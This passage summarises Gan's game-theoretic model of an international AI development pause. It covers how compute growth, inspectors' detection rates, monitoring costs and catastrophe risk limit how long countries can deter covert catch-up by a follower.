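Inspectors also have less time as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months while their models stay frozen, so a cheating follower could catch up faster each year. At the start, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but after two years it would need only 5.7. To keep a 32% chance of catching it in time, inspectors would have to raise their yearly detection rate from 32% to about 55%. Both rates are well above the 11% to 15% that past covert programmes suggest.

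More monitoring costs more, and each country will pay only up to what it gains from the agreement. In the main example, the cost of deterrence exceeds that gain after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement from starting. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research makes cooperation more valuable and extends the original limit to 25.5 months. Closer rivals have less time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the two could not sustain an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

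These dates should not be read as forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The model also assumes that the follower secretly resumes its entire research programme. A project confined to a small hidden cluster would take much longer to catch up. Finally, the time limit shrinks because compute grows during the pause. If the countries also froze their stocks of chips, the limit would largely stop shrinking, but Plan A could no longer keep covert projects behind by adding declared compute.

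In Gan's model, even perfect detection can fail to deter cheating. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is as high as 80%, a leader that discovers cheating would rather stay paused than join the race. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 28% instead, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding the race is worth less, and at the original monitoring cost the agreement fails almost immediately.
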